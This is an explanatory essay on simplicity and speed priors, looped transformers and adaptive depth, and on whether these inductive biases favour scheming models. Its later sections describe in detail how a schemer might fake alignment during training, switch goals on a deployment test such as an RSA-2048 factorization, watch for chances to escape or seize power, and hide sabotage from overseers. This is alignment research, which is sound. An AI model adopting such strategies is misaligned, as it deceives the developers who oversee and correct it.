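# How weight sharing and adaptive depth affect the simplicity and speed priors

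## What are simplicity and speed priors, and what is a looped model?

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers it stores, until its outputs fit a set of examples. Many settings of the parameters usually fit the examples about equally well but can behave quite differently on other inputs. Inductive bias is whatever makes training pick one of these settings over the others. It can come from the layout of the network, the method of adjusting the parameters, or a penalty that the developers add.

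Suppose, for example, that the training data are 10,000 sums of two numbers between 000 and 999, out of a million possible pairs. The schoolbook method of adding columns from the right and carrying fits all of them. So does a table that stores those 10,000 answers and returns zero for every other pair. But on the remaining 990,000 pairs, the schoolbook method is right and the table is almost always wrong.

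The schoolbook method is short to write down and takes several steps to run. The table is enormous, but on a machine with fast memory it needs only one lookup. A simplicity prior is a preference for algorithms that take little information to specify, and it favours the schoolbook method. A speed prior is a preference for algorithms that take little computation to run, and if it is strong enough it favours the table. ("Prior" is a term from probability theory for the weight a hypothesis has before any data come in.)

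### Description length

The description length of an algorithm is the number of bits it takes to write it in a chosen language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A sequence of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A sequence of a million fair coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program much shorter than the sequence will output it.

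Both quantities depend on the language. The schoolbook method of addition takes only a few bits to describe in a language with a built-in command for addition, but in a language without one, the programmer has to spell it out. A universal machine can run a program for any other machine if it first reads a description of that machine, which serves as a translator. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) use this fact in the set-up of *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. Changing the language therefore changes a description length by at most the length of the translator. That constant hardly matters for very large objects, but it can determine which of two short algorithms is preferred. In a neural network, the closest thing to a language is the architecture.

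The standard simplicity prior goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. In this prior, a universal machine runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. A given program of n bits has probability 2^−n, so every extra bit halves its weight, and the prior probability of an output is the sum of the weights of all programs that produce it. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) uses gravity to illustrate the appeal of favoring simplicity. We expect apples to fall in other galaxies, though nobody has watched one do so, because a theory with separate laws for distant planets would be more complicated. The prior ignores running time, so two programs of the same length get the same weight even if one takes a second and the other takes a billion years.

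### Ways to count speed

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time, and its running time is the number of steps it takes. That number varies with the input, so a speed prior has to penalise either the average over some range of inputs or the maximum. For example, an algorithm that takes 10 steps on each of 99 inputs and 10,000 on the hundredth has a maximum of 10,000 steps but an average of only about 110. Penalising the average therefore puts only a small penalty on long computations that are rare, while penalising the maximum puts none on extra steps for easy inputs, as long as they stay within the maximum.

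Other speed priors use the size or depth of a circuit, a set of logic gates wired from inputs to outputs with no cycles. Circuit size is the number of gates. Circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, which is the time the circuit would need if all independent gates worked at once. A circuit cannot use a gate twice, so it needs eight copies of a calculation to repeat it eight times. Repetition therefore adds little to description length, but each copy adds all of its gates to circuit size. If each copy has to wait for the one before it, each also adds its full depth.

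Leonid Levin's measure Kt puts length and time on one scale:

Kt(x) = the minimum, over all programs p that output x, of |p| + log₂ t(p, x)

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes to output x. Because Kt uses the logarithm of the time, each doubling of the running time adds only one bit. Running a thousand times as long adds about 10 bits, and running a million times as long adds about 20. In the addition example, the answers in the table alone take up about 110,000 bits, while the table's faster running time saves only a handful. The schoolbook method therefore has a much lower Kt, even though Kt penalizes it for being slower.

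Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned the same trade-off into a probability distribution. He postulated that the total probability of everything that no method can compute within time t should shrink at least in proportion to 1/t. A coin-tossing procedure satisfies this postulate. A machine starts with an allowance of one step. Whenever it uses up its allowance, it tosses a coin; heads doubles the allowance and tails ends the run. Whenever it needs another bit of program, it tosses a coin to choose the bit and halves the allowance. Each doubling of a computation's running time requires one more toss to come up heads, which halves the computation's probability and so again counts as one bit.

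Schmidhuber's prior penalizes program length more than Kt does. Filan and colleagues prove that a program's weight under this prior is, up to a constant factor, 2^(−2|p|) / t. Each bit of the program requires two coin tosses, one to choose the bit and one to restore the time allowance, which the added bit halves. Filan and colleagues' own variant follows Kt exactly and gives a weight of 2^(−|p|) / t. Writers on AI safety use "speed prior" more loosely, for any of the measures above and for any tradeoff between bits and steps.

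All these formulas include a length term, which they need for the probabilities to add up to one. Adding unreachable code to a program that stops after ten steps can produce infinitely many programs that also stop after ten steps. If the weights depended only on time, all of these programs would have the same weight, and infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. A length term solves this problem by giving longer programs less weight. A prior on circuit size also avoids the problem, because only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates when the inputs and gate types are fixed. But the number of gates is itself a kind of description length, so a prior on circuit size contains a simplicity prior.

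### Weights and activations

A neural network holds information in its weights and its activations. Training sets the weights, or parameters, which the developer stores and which are the same for every input. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular input, and they last only as long as the computation needs them. The weights affect description length, while the work of computing activations affects speed. If the network can compute something from its input, the weights don't need to store it, but computing it takes steps each time.

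Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions in the text, and then another step processes each position separately. The model then gives a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary transformers are untied, which means that each layer has its own weights and runs once.

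### The anatomy of a looped model

A looped model applies one block of layers several times before it gives an output. This is a form of weight sharing, the use of the same parameters at several depths of a network. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, describe a clear case, a model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters. It computes each prediction as follows:

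1. Two input layers, the prelude, turn the tokens into an internal representation, e.
2. The model fills a working state, s₀, with random numbers.
3. A shared block of four layers, R, combines e with s₀ into a new state, s₁ = R(e, s₀). The same block then computes s₂ = R(e, s₁), and so on for r passes.
4. Two output layers, the coda, turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

The weights of R stay the same on every pass, while the state, which *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) calls the "evolving latent state", changes. Huginn stores eight layers, but with 32 passes it applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence, and this number is its effective depth. R receives e again on every pass because, like a method that improves a guess step by step, it needs the data at each step. In training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes at random, with an average of 32,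 so that R would learn to work at many depths.

Other looped models repeat different layers, repeat them in a different order, or carry different information between passes. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a family of models that have no separate input and output layers and repeat the whole stack. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares the Ouro and Huginn types, each built from 28 stored layers. The Ouro type ran all 28 four times, and the Huginn type ran the first 8 once, the middle 12 eight times and the last 8 once, so both have an effective depth of 112. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeats each layer before moving on, so three layers run in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 instead of 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Bai, 2026) proposes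 a variant in which each pass starts again from the tokens and takes from the preceding pass only what attention has stored about earlier positions. Because the designs vary so much, a finding about one looped model may not hold for another.

### Two fair comparisons

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, write k × L for a model that loops a block of k layers L times and has no separate input or output layers. Its effective depth is kL. An equal-parameter comparison uses a k × 1 model, which stores the same number of layers but runs each once. An equal-compute comparison uses a kL × 1 model, which does the same amount of work per token but stores L times as many layers.

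A looped model can score higher than an untied model with the same number of parameters but lower than an untied model that uses the same amount of computation. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the untied 28-layer model of Huang and colleagues scored 12.8%. Looped models with the same number of parameters scored 20.8% when the whole stack was looped and 32.8% when only the middle layers were. The untied 112-layer model, which matched the looped models in computation, scored 47.6%.

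The equal-compute comparison better isolates inductive bias. An untied kL × 1 model can represent everything the k × L model can, since its layers could be L identical copies of the block, so if the looped model does better at something, the difference must come from which solutions training reaches. The equal-parameter comparison mixes that effect with the benefit of the looped model's extra computation.

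Compute is also easy to miscount when comparing models. Gao and colleagues multiply all of Huginn's 3.5 billion parameters by its 32 passes and conclude that it should be compared with a 112-billion-parameter model. But only about 1.5 billion of those parameters are in the repeated block, and counting the rest once gives about 50 billion, the figure Geiping and colleagues use. Gao and colleagues matched their own models, the Loopie series, by measured training time. By that measure, their 20-billion-parameter model equals its untied reference, although it does about 1.4 times as much nominal layer work per token.

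Loopie is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. Most of the largest language models now have this form, and whether looping helps them at equal compute is still disputed. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gains from further passes fade quickly and can turn into losses, which is why earlier work usually stopped at two. It proposes a design meant to overcome that limit.

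### Adaptive depth

A shared block can run any number of times, so the number of passes can vary by input or by token, which is called adaptive depth. The idea predates the transformer. *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024) traces it to a "halting neuron" that Schmidhuber proposed in 2012 and to Alex Graves's Adaptive Computation Time of 2016. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied it to the first looped transformer. Each position in the text could stop independently, and its state then stayed fixed until the others had stopped or the model had reached a maximum number of passes. On simple reading questions, the model averaged 2.3 passes when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 when it depended on two and 3.8 when it depended on three. Among the large looped language models that came later, Huginn, trained on 800 billion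 tokens, allows the user to choose the number of passes. Ouro, trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, has an exit gate, a small added component that gives a probability of stopping after each pass. The Loopie models are looped but not adaptive, since they always make two passes.

Leading commercial models may also use looping. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (3 September 2026), described OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a recurrent-depth model, another name for a looped model. It also included a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who said that the computation graph of the company's most advanced models, including Astra, is at most about twice as deep as GPT-4's. If he is right, any looping in Astra adds far less depth than it does in Huginn. After the model's release, Raschka (2026) still treated the talk about its architecture as rumour in *GPT-6 Astra,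 Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*.

### Schemers

A schemer is a model that performs well in training so that it can later gain power to pursue its own goal. During training, it can behave just like a model with the goals its developers intended.

Like the schoolbook method and the table, the two models both fit the same training data, so inductive bias determines which one training produces. According to a prominent argument in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, a simplicity prior favours schemers and a speed prior disfavours them. Looping is relevant to both priors because it reduces the number of weights needed for a given depth and, with adaptive depth, lets the amount of computation vary with the input. The question is whether training a looped model is more likely to produce a schemer than training an untied one, and if so, by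 how much.

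## Why would simplicity favour schemers and speed disfavour them?

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made the argument in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* ("Deceptive alignment" is another name for scheming.) He assumes that developers will eventually set training tasks so varied and hard that a model can score well only if it fully understands what they want. Both a schemer and a model that shares the developers' aims can meet that condition.

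Hubinger considers two ways in which inductive bias could determine whether training produces a schemer. The outcome might depend on the order in which a model develops its abilities, and he has a separate argument for expecting schemers in that case. Alternatively, similar training runs might all reach much the same solution regardless of that order, so that only general properties of the finished algorithm matter, such as its length and running time. He leaned slightly towards this second view, and the argument about simplicity and speed depends on it.

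### What a schemer stores and what it computes

Hubinger pictures a model as three parts. A world model holds what the model knows and predicts the results of actions. An optimisation procedure searches for actions that achieve a goal, which makes it a form of internal search, a computation inside the trained network that generates options and compares them against an objective. The last part is the goal itself. The description length of the whole is then:

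length of model = length of world model + length of optimisation procedure + length of goal

Hubinger doubts that real networks divide so neatly, but he expects conclusions from this picture to carry over. Any model that does well on hard and varied tasks needs a good world model and a good optimisation procedure, so he takes these two parts to be the same in every candidate. Only the goal differs, and he compares three possibilities:

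- An internally aligned model stores the training goal, the thing developers want, in full.
- A corrigibly aligned model stores a pointer, an instruction such as "do whatever the developers ask", and uses its world model to find out what that is.
- A deceptively aligned model, or schemer, stores some unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins.

He illustrates them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, another alignment researcher, about people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he shares God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do what it says. Blaise Pascal, famous for his wager on God's existence, follows it because he wants to stay out of hell. Only one set of values would lead someone to follow it as Christ does, while there are a few ways to identify the right text as Luther does, and almost any long-term interest would give someone Pascal's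 reason.

The pointer has to point at exactly the right thing, which makes it more complex than the schemer's goal, even though the two may look equally simple. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. That is usually its mother, but a duckling that humans raise will follow a human. Similarly, "what the person in that chair says" and "what the head of the company says" will usually agree, but sufficiently varied training will include cases where they don't, and ruling out the wrong pointers takes more bits.

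A schemer avoids this extra length because any long-term goal gives it a reason to do well in training, so it can have the simplest one. As the developers' wishes become more complicated, the aligned models get longer while the shortest schemer stays the same length, so past some point the schemer is the shortest of the three.

The schemer still has to know what training rewards, but it can work this out from its world model while it runs. Its weights then don't have to store the answer, which shortens its description but takes time. An internally aligned model can start on its task at once, and a corrigibly aligned one only has to look up what its pointer refers to. A schemer first has to reason that it wants gold coins, that it will get more of them later if it scores well now, and that it should therefore find out what this task rewards. A speed prior disfavours schemers because of this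 extra instrumental reasoning.

Schemers' simplicity advantage depends on the training goal being complicated. Hubinger thinks models trained only to predict text are less likely to scheme, because "predict the next token" is about as simple as any long-term goal. He expects a greater risk of scheming when developers then train models for something like human approval.

He also doubts that a speed prior will prevent scheming. Developers keep building larger models because extra computation lets a model run simpler algorithms that work better, and he argues that a strong speed prior would make models generalise badly. His best guess was that training favours schemers by default, but he did not know by how much. He suggests that a modest measure such as combining several models might close a gap of 10 bits, but a gap of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training.

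### Shavit's three programs

Yonadav Shavit discussed the question with Hubinger at length and came to a more hopeful conclusion. In *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive* (2022), Shavit wrote the competing models as short toy programs. The programs all contain the same internal search and the same knowledge of the world, including that there is a world outside training.

The fast honest program looks up a stored goal that fits the training task and searches for the action that best serves that goal. It is honest only in that it has no hidden goal. The stored goal might still make it act badly on new tasks.

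The simple deceptive program stores only the simplest possible goal. It combines the training task and the outside world into one planning problem, and its search finds that the best way to serve the goal is to get through training. To do that, it has to work out what training rewards and then do it.

The fast deceptive program stores both goals and a test for whether training is over. For example, the test might check whether anyone has factored RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Nobody had factored it when Shavit wrote, so developers could not fake a positive result during training. The program follows the training goal until the test succeeds, then switches to the other goal.

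| Program | What it stores besides the search and world knowledge | What it runs besides the search on the current task |
|---|---|---|
| Fast honest | Training goal | Look-up of the training goal |
| Simple deceptive | Simplest goal; code that combines the task with the outside world | Combining the two; planning for the outside world; working out the training goal |
| Fast deceptive | Training goal; simplest goal; test for deployment | Test for deployment; look-up of the training goal |

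The fast deceptive program is slightly longer and slower than the fast honest one, so both priors disfavour it. Shavit concludes that these priors would not produce a schemer of this type, though the order in which a model acquires abilities during training still might.

The simple deceptive program is the serious competitor. It is shorter than the fast honest program whenever the training goal takes more bits than the simplest goal and the combining code together. But it is always slower, because it works out its strategy and the training goal afresh in every episode, which is one complete run at a task. The winner depends on the exchange rate between bits and steps. If one bit of length counts as much as λ steps of running time, the combined prior favours the simple deceptive program when:

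λ × (bits saved) > extra steps

Suppose that storing the training goal takes 1,000 bits, that the simplest goal and the combining code together take 400, and that the schemer's extra planning takes 3,000 steps. The schemer saves 600 bits, so it is favoured overall if a bit counts for more than 5 steps and disfavoured if a bit counts for fewer.

Shavit restates this as a question of whether it is more efficient to store a useful fact or to rederive it each time. Storing seemed more efficient to Shavit under most reasonable ways of weighing storage against computation, because a search for the right answer also has to consider several wrong ones. The game of Go gives some support, since a player with good rules of thumb does much better in limited time than one who reasons from the rules alone. Shavit offers this as an intuition and does not measure the trade-off between storage and computation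 for any network.

Readers raised two main objections. In one, they doubted that training could produce a general search procedure with an empty slot for a goal, because a network's goals may be inseparable from its ways of pursuing them. Shavit agreed that a real network would look nothing like the toy programs, but argued that tangled goals would help the case. If a goal consists of many learned habits, a schemer can't easily switch from one goal to another.

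Another reader argued that working out what training rewards takes a capable model almost no extra work, since it has to understand its task in detail anyway. Shavit replied that a non-scheming program could then use the same shortcut and store only "find out what is wanted here and do it". For example, a customer-service chatbot with that instruction works out that people want polite help and provides it. A chatbot whose goal is to make paperclips first has to work out that it can't make many now, that it might be able to later, and that it should satisfy its overseers until then. It then has to do everything the other chatbot does.

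This reply turns the non-schemer into Hubinger's corrigibly aligned model. It also makes the schemer's advantage in simplicity much smaller, because we now compare its simple goal with a short instruction to find out what people want. The reader answered that "I want X" is still shorter in English, and that nobody knows which is shorter in the "language" of a neural network.

### How many parameters a simpler goal saves

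In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to quantify both effects. He measures simplicity by the number of parameters a network uses for an algorithm, which avoids the choice of a programming language. This measure also explains why training would favour simple algorithms, since parameters that one task doesn't need can be used for other tasks that increase reward.

Carlsmith bounds how many parameters a schemer could save by estimating how many a large language model uses per concept. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, to represent concepts about as complex as honesty. If it has at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes up at most a million parameters on average. A schemer whose own goal took only one parameter would then save at most 999,999 by leaving honesty out of its goal. That is about 0.0001% of the model's parameters,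 and Carlsmith considers the estimate generous to the schemer.

The schemer's true advantage in simplicity is probably much smaller, because it has to represent honesty anyway. It needs to understand what training rewards to do well, so its world model contains the same concepts as an honest model's. The only relevant complexity is therefore what it takes to turn a concept the model already has into a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but someone who understands both doesn't necessarily need more machinery to pursue it than to pursue pleasure.

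Hubinger's idea of goals as pointers could preserve some of the schemer's simplicity advantage. Suppose the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list and its goal is a number on that list. If the training goal is number 12,634 and some goal that would motivate scheming is among the first 100, the schemer's pointer takes at most 7 bits, while the pointer to the training goal takes 14. Carlsmith regards this as probably the best form of the simplicity argument, because a schemer can use whichever suitable goal is easiest to point to.

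It also puts a much lower limit on the saving. Suppose the list has 2^50 concepts, or about a quadrillion. Each can be labelled with a different 50-bit number, so an efficient scheme needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal that would make an honest model do well has a pointer of average length, and each bit takes one parameter, the schemer saves at most about 50 parameters. That is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. The limit depends only weakly on the number of concepts, and with a million of them it would be about 20 parameters.

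This saving is so small that any extra machinery for scheming could cancel it. Carlsmith suggests that reasoning about reward, and about when to stop cooperating, might need parameters of its own. In Hubinger's picture, it needs none, because the general search procedure can reason about training as it would about anything else. That answer is weaker if real networks rely on many specialised procedures, since a schemer might then need some that an honest model lacks. *Deception I ain't got time for that* (2022), a follow-up to Shavit's post, makes a similar point about a stored test for deployment, which adds length, so even a simplicity prior could disfavour some schemers.

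Carlsmith also finds it hard to believe what a strong simplicity prior would predict about schemers' goals. If training selects hard for the simplest long-term goal and the route training takes doesn't matter, a schemer should end up with that goal even if the goal has no connection to what it was trained on. A model trained to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that happened to be simplest. One could reply that goals which come up often in training are simpler for the model to adopt, but what the developers want comes up most often, so the same effect would help the honest model too.

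If training keeps replacing goals with simpler ones, a model whose goal is not yet the simplest also has less reason to scheme. A schemer is supposed to do well in training partly to protect its goal from change, but this model would lose its goal anyway.

### How many steps scheming takes

To estimate how much time scheming takes, Carlsmith imagines a 1,000-layer network with no recurrence, which performs at most 10,000 sequential steps for each input. He supposes that a schemer needs at least ten steps to decide to do well in training, and that it does no useful work on the task until it has finished them. Ten steps out of 10,000 is 0.1% of the computation.

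| | Assumption | Share of the model's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Schemer's extra reasoning | 10 of 10,000 serial steps | 0.1% of computation |
| Schemer's saving, upper limit | 1 million of 1 trillion parameters | 0.0001% of parameters |
| Schemer's saving, pointer only | 50 of 1 trillion parameters | 0.000000005% of parameters |

On the more generous estimate, the share lost is a thousand times the share saved, and on the pointer estimate it is 20 million times. Carlsmith concludes that the loss in speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity.

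That conclusion assumes that training treats a percentage of the computation as roughly comparable to a percentage of the parameters. Formal priors give the opposite answer. Levin's Kt adds one bit for each doubling of a program's running time, so running 0.1% longer adds only about 0.0014 bits, and a schemer whose goal was even one bit shorter would be favoured. Under Solomonoff's prior, a saving of 50 bits would make the schemer about a quadrillion times as probable. Whether 50 bits is negligible or decisive therefore depends on whether a network's inductive bias works at all like a prior over programs.

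Carlsmith's comparison fits better with the idea that speed matters because it affects reward. Steps a model uses for scheming are not available for its task, so the model scores worse if the task needs them. A commenter on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) argued that slowness can only count against a way of thinking by lowering reward, in which case the preference for speed isn't really a prior. If so, ten wasted steps make no difference on any input where the model has steps to spare.

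An untied network runs all its layers on every input, so its size sets a hard cap on serial steps and it gains nothing by finishing early. *Deception I ain't got time for that* points out that a prior on maximum time therefore has no effect on a model that schemes only when its task is easy. Hubinger thought a prior on average time could help, but expected it to give a model that schemes on some inputs and not on others. Scheming is wasted effort on an easy input, but it may be the easiest way to solve a hard one, which already requires long reasoning.

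The ten steps also cover only the decision to do well in training. A schemer has to keep checking whether it could now escape or seize power, and developers who test it with fake opportunities make this harder. Carlsmith compares this to choosing when to commit a crime in a police state, where the police constantly set traps and control much of what people can learn. If the schemer also sabotages its developers' work, it has to hide what it does and keep its story consistent. He expects all this to take more reasoning than the decision to do well in training, though a model far more capable than its overseers might find it trivial.

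Different parts of a layer work at the same time, so a schemer might reason about its situation while the rest of the network starts on the task. It would then lose a little of the network's width for ten steps, and the loss could be far below 0.1%. A speed prior that counts only serial steps, such as one on circuit depth, would not count this reasoning at all.

A schemer might also avoid repeating the decision by reaching the conclusion "do well in training" once and storing it. Carlsmith answers that a stored conclusion takes up parameters just as a stored goal does, so the schemer loses part of its advantage in simplicity. Training might also keep the conclusion, which produces the good behaviour, and discard the long-term goal that first led to it, in which case the model would no longer be a schemer.

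If the model has a memory outside its weights, it could store the conclusion there. Carlsmith thinks this would take about the same resources as storing it in the weights, but allows that there may be important differences. *Deception I ain't got time for that* treats memory that persists between episodes as a serious weakness of speed priors, because a model that works out a deceptive plan once can then reuse it many times. But the model still has to check for an opportunity again whenever circumstances change, so storing the conclusion saves only part of the computation.

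### Whether training would notice

All these differences are small, and training may not remove such small inefficiencies. The degree to which it leaves them in place is called slack. For the estimates above to matter, training would have to be sensitive to differences of 0.1% in a model's computation, or of a millionth or less of its parameters. Carlsmith suspects that both effects could be negligible next to larger influences, such as how early developers stop training or how much room they give the model to write out its reasoning.

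A developer could try to reduce the slack with a sharp speed prior. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* describes the hope that this might "squeeze out" the extra thinking that scheming requires, because the model has to do that thinking alongside its task. The post also gives the rebuttal that fast programs may themselves contain internal search.

If training has too much slack for either effect to matter, the case for or against schemers must rest on something else. Carlsmith gives most weight to a looser version of the argument about the many Pascals: many goals would lead a model to scheme, so scheming deserves a substantial probability until someone finds a good reason to rule it out. He sees this as a reason to stay uncertain and does not think it shows that training prefers schemers.

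Carlsmith calls his calculation "very initial and hazy", and writes that it isn't clear "how it applies to models with more recurrent processing". His imagined network has separate parameters for every layer, so making it deeper also makes it larger. In a looped model such as Huginn, running the shared block for more passes would make ten steps of scheming a smaller share of the computation without adding parameters.

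## Do these priors apply to neural networks, and what does weight sharing make cheap?

Running a shared block for longer matters to the argument about schemers only if description length and running time influence what training produces, which critics of the simplicity argument doubt. Solomonoff's prior compares programs of different lengths, and speed priors compare programs or circuits that take different amounts of computation. Training a network makes neither comparison, because developers choose the number of layers, their width and the order of operations in advance, and training changes only the weights. Every network that training could produce therefore has the same size and, in an untied model, the same running time.

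Hubinger largely agrees about speed. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he describes it as traditionally "more of a hard cap than a soft bias" in machine learning.

The objection has less force against simplicity, because a preference for simple programs can arise even when all programs have the same length.

### Simplicity among programs of equal length

Suppose a machine reads strings of exactly 30 bits. If a program needs only the first 10 bits, the other 20 can be anything, so about a million strings encode it. Only 32 strings encode a program that needs 25 bits. If every string is equally likely, the 10-bit program is 32,768 times as probable as the 25-bit one, which is the same ratio as under Solomonoff's prior.

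In *From SLT to AIT*, Lucius Bushnaq (2025) uses this fact to connect Solomonoff's theory with neural networks. Bushnaq starts with a machine that gives equal probability to all programs of one length, then limits its memory and stops every program after a fixed number of steps. The machine can no longer predict everything a computer could in principle predict. But if some short program predicts the data well within those limits, the machine will do almost as well, with a total extra error of at most that program's length in bits.

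This machine has a simplicity prior and a cap on running time. A program that stops early gets no extra weight, which matches Hubinger's description of how networks treat speed.

A network also has something like the unused bits. If some of a solution's weights don't affect the output, they can take any value. Weights that only need to be roughly right can vary over a range. Such a solution fills a larger share of the space of parameter settings, so a learner that starts by treating all settings as equally likely will still favour it.

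### A bound for Bayesian learning

Bushnaq's result for networks is about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives every parameter setting a weight. After each example, it multiplies each setting's weight by the probability that setting assigned to the correct answer. Its prediction is the weighted average of the settings' predictions.

Bushnaq assumes that all settings within some finite region start with equal weight, although the derivation also works for other starting distributions, such as a bell curve. For any setting w in the region and any tolerance ε, the bound over n examples is:

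total error of the learner ≤ total error of w + nε + C(w, ε)

C(w, ε) = log₂ (volume of the whole region / volume of the settings that match w to within ε)

Errors are in bits, and two settings match if the log probabilities they give differ by at most ε on every possible input. C is the number of bits needed to specify w to that precision. If the matching settings fill one part in 2^1000 of the region, C is 1,000 bits. With an ε of 0.001 bits and a million examples, the learner's total error exceeds that of w by at most 2,000 bits, or 0.002 bits per example. A smaller ε reduces the middle term but raises C, because fewer settings match.

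The bound doesn't assume that new inputs resemble old ones. Singular learning theory (the "SLT" in the title) is the usual mathematical account of Bayesian learning in networks, and it assumes that all inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. We can therefore conclude little from it about a model that trains on photographs of animals outdoors and then has to recognise animals indoors. To avoid that assumption, Bushnaq has to compare settings on every input the network might receive, whereas the usual theory requires only an average over the training distribution.

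This matters for scheming because a schemer and an honest model may differ only on inputs that training never includes. Under Bushnaq's definition, they are still different solutions with different volumes, so if both predict the training data equally well, a Bayesian learner with a uniform prior will give them probability in proportion to their volumes. The bound doesn't determine which volume is larger.

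It also doesn't guarantee good behaviour after training, because it limits only the total error, which could all fall on a few important inputs. Giving the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10 bits of error, so a limit of 1,000 bits would allow about a hundred such mistakes.

### Recurrent networks and program length

A solution with a small volume is hard to specify in the parameters of a particular network, but it is not necessarily a long program. Bushnaq offers two conjectures about how volume relates to program length.

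One conjecture is that a bounded universal machine can predict about as well as any Bayesian network, with a penalty equal to the number of bits it takes to describe the network's architecture. Bushnaq thinks something like this is true, because a computer with enough time and memory can simulate any network. The reverse conjecture, that a Bayesian network can predict about as well as any bounded program, is probably false for many architectures, because the proof defines networks broadly enough to include a family of polynomials, and a polynomial can't run arbitrary programs.

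Recurrent networks can, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps and read them back in. Bushnaq first expected this ability to be enough for the reverse conjecture to hold, but proving it for transformers turned out to be harder than that. The conjecture might require the architecture to have some further property.

*Proof idea*, an earlier sketch by Bushnaq, explains why recurrence should matter. In a network that can reuse its parameters over time, the volume of a solution should be related to the length of a program. In a purely feed-forward network, the volume should be more closely related to the complexity of a circuit, which needs a new copy of a calculation for each repetition. A looped transformer reuses parameters within a single prediction, so one would expect volume to be related to program length there too, at least for the part that repeats. This is an extrapolation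 from the sketch, and nobody has proved it for looped transformers.

A commenter on *Proof idea* objected that program length doesn't appear automatically just because a network can run programs. In Solomonoff's theory, program length enters through the choice of prior. When parameters vary continuously, the prior affects only a constant term in the error, while the main term grows with the logarithm of the number of examples. That term's coefficient measures how quickly the volume around a solution shrinks as the tolerance tightens. The commenter knew of one setting in which unused program bits lower this coefficient, so a link to program length is possible, but it needs a proof for each kind of model.

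### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Developers train networks with gradient descent rather than by considering every parameter setting. Gradient descent starts from one random setting and repeatedly makes a small change that reduces the error. Bushnaq regards this as a way to approximate Bayesian learning with less compute. Simple solutions occupy more of the parameter space, so small changes are more likely to lead to them.

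The approximation can fail badly. Suppose an input has 100 bits, and the label says whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. There are 2^100 possible subsets. Each random example rules out about half of those that remain, so a Bayesian learner needs only slightly more than 100 examples. Gradient descent gets almost no signal, because any wrong subset, even one that differs from the right one by a single bit, gives the right answer on exactly half of all inputs. *Proof idea* cites this parity problem as one that Bayesian learning can solve and gradient descent can't.

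One could try to close the gap by training directly for short descriptions. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some objectives for transformers give the best possible compression of any dataset, up to a constant, as the limits on computing resources rise. But it also finds that these objectives may be hard to optimise. So a suitable simplicity prior can exist for an architecture even if gradient descent can't optimise for it.

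The critics prefer to study what real networks learn, and such studies show that architecture has a large influence. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced two fixed mathematical functions inside a transformer with adjustable curves. They tuned the curves on data held out from ordinary training, froze them, and used them in new models trained from scratch. The new models learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast. On some tasks, a standard transformer fitted all its training data but still made mistakes on new examples, and the altered architecture removed those mistakes.

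Few of these benefits transferred between algorithmic tasks, except closely related ones such as addition and addition with the digits reversed. Many altered models did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they had not been tuned for. On ordinary language, the gains were small but transferred better. Teney and colleagues did not test looping, but their results suggest that its effects will also depend on the task.

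### Storing a step once

In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave weight sharing as an example of a strong simplicity prior. He was asking whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a "daemon", his word for something much like a schemer. He suspected that it couldn't, but thought the question mattered little in itself, since almost all realistic learning methods favour simplicity as well as small circuits.

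Ordinary transformers already share weights across tokens, and looped transformers also share them across depth by applying the same layers repeatedly. A task about following directions on a map illustrates what this saves. The map has N places, each with a red exit and a blue exit that lead to other places. Each question consists of a starting place and a list of eight colours, and the answer is the place reached by taking the exits of those colours in order.

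To take one step, a model needs the destination of every exit, which is 2N facts. Suppose storing them takes P parameters. A looped model can store them once and take one step on each pass, while its activations store the current place. An untied model can't go back to an earlier layer to look up the next exit. If it copies the step, it has to store the facts at eight depths, which takes 8P parameters.

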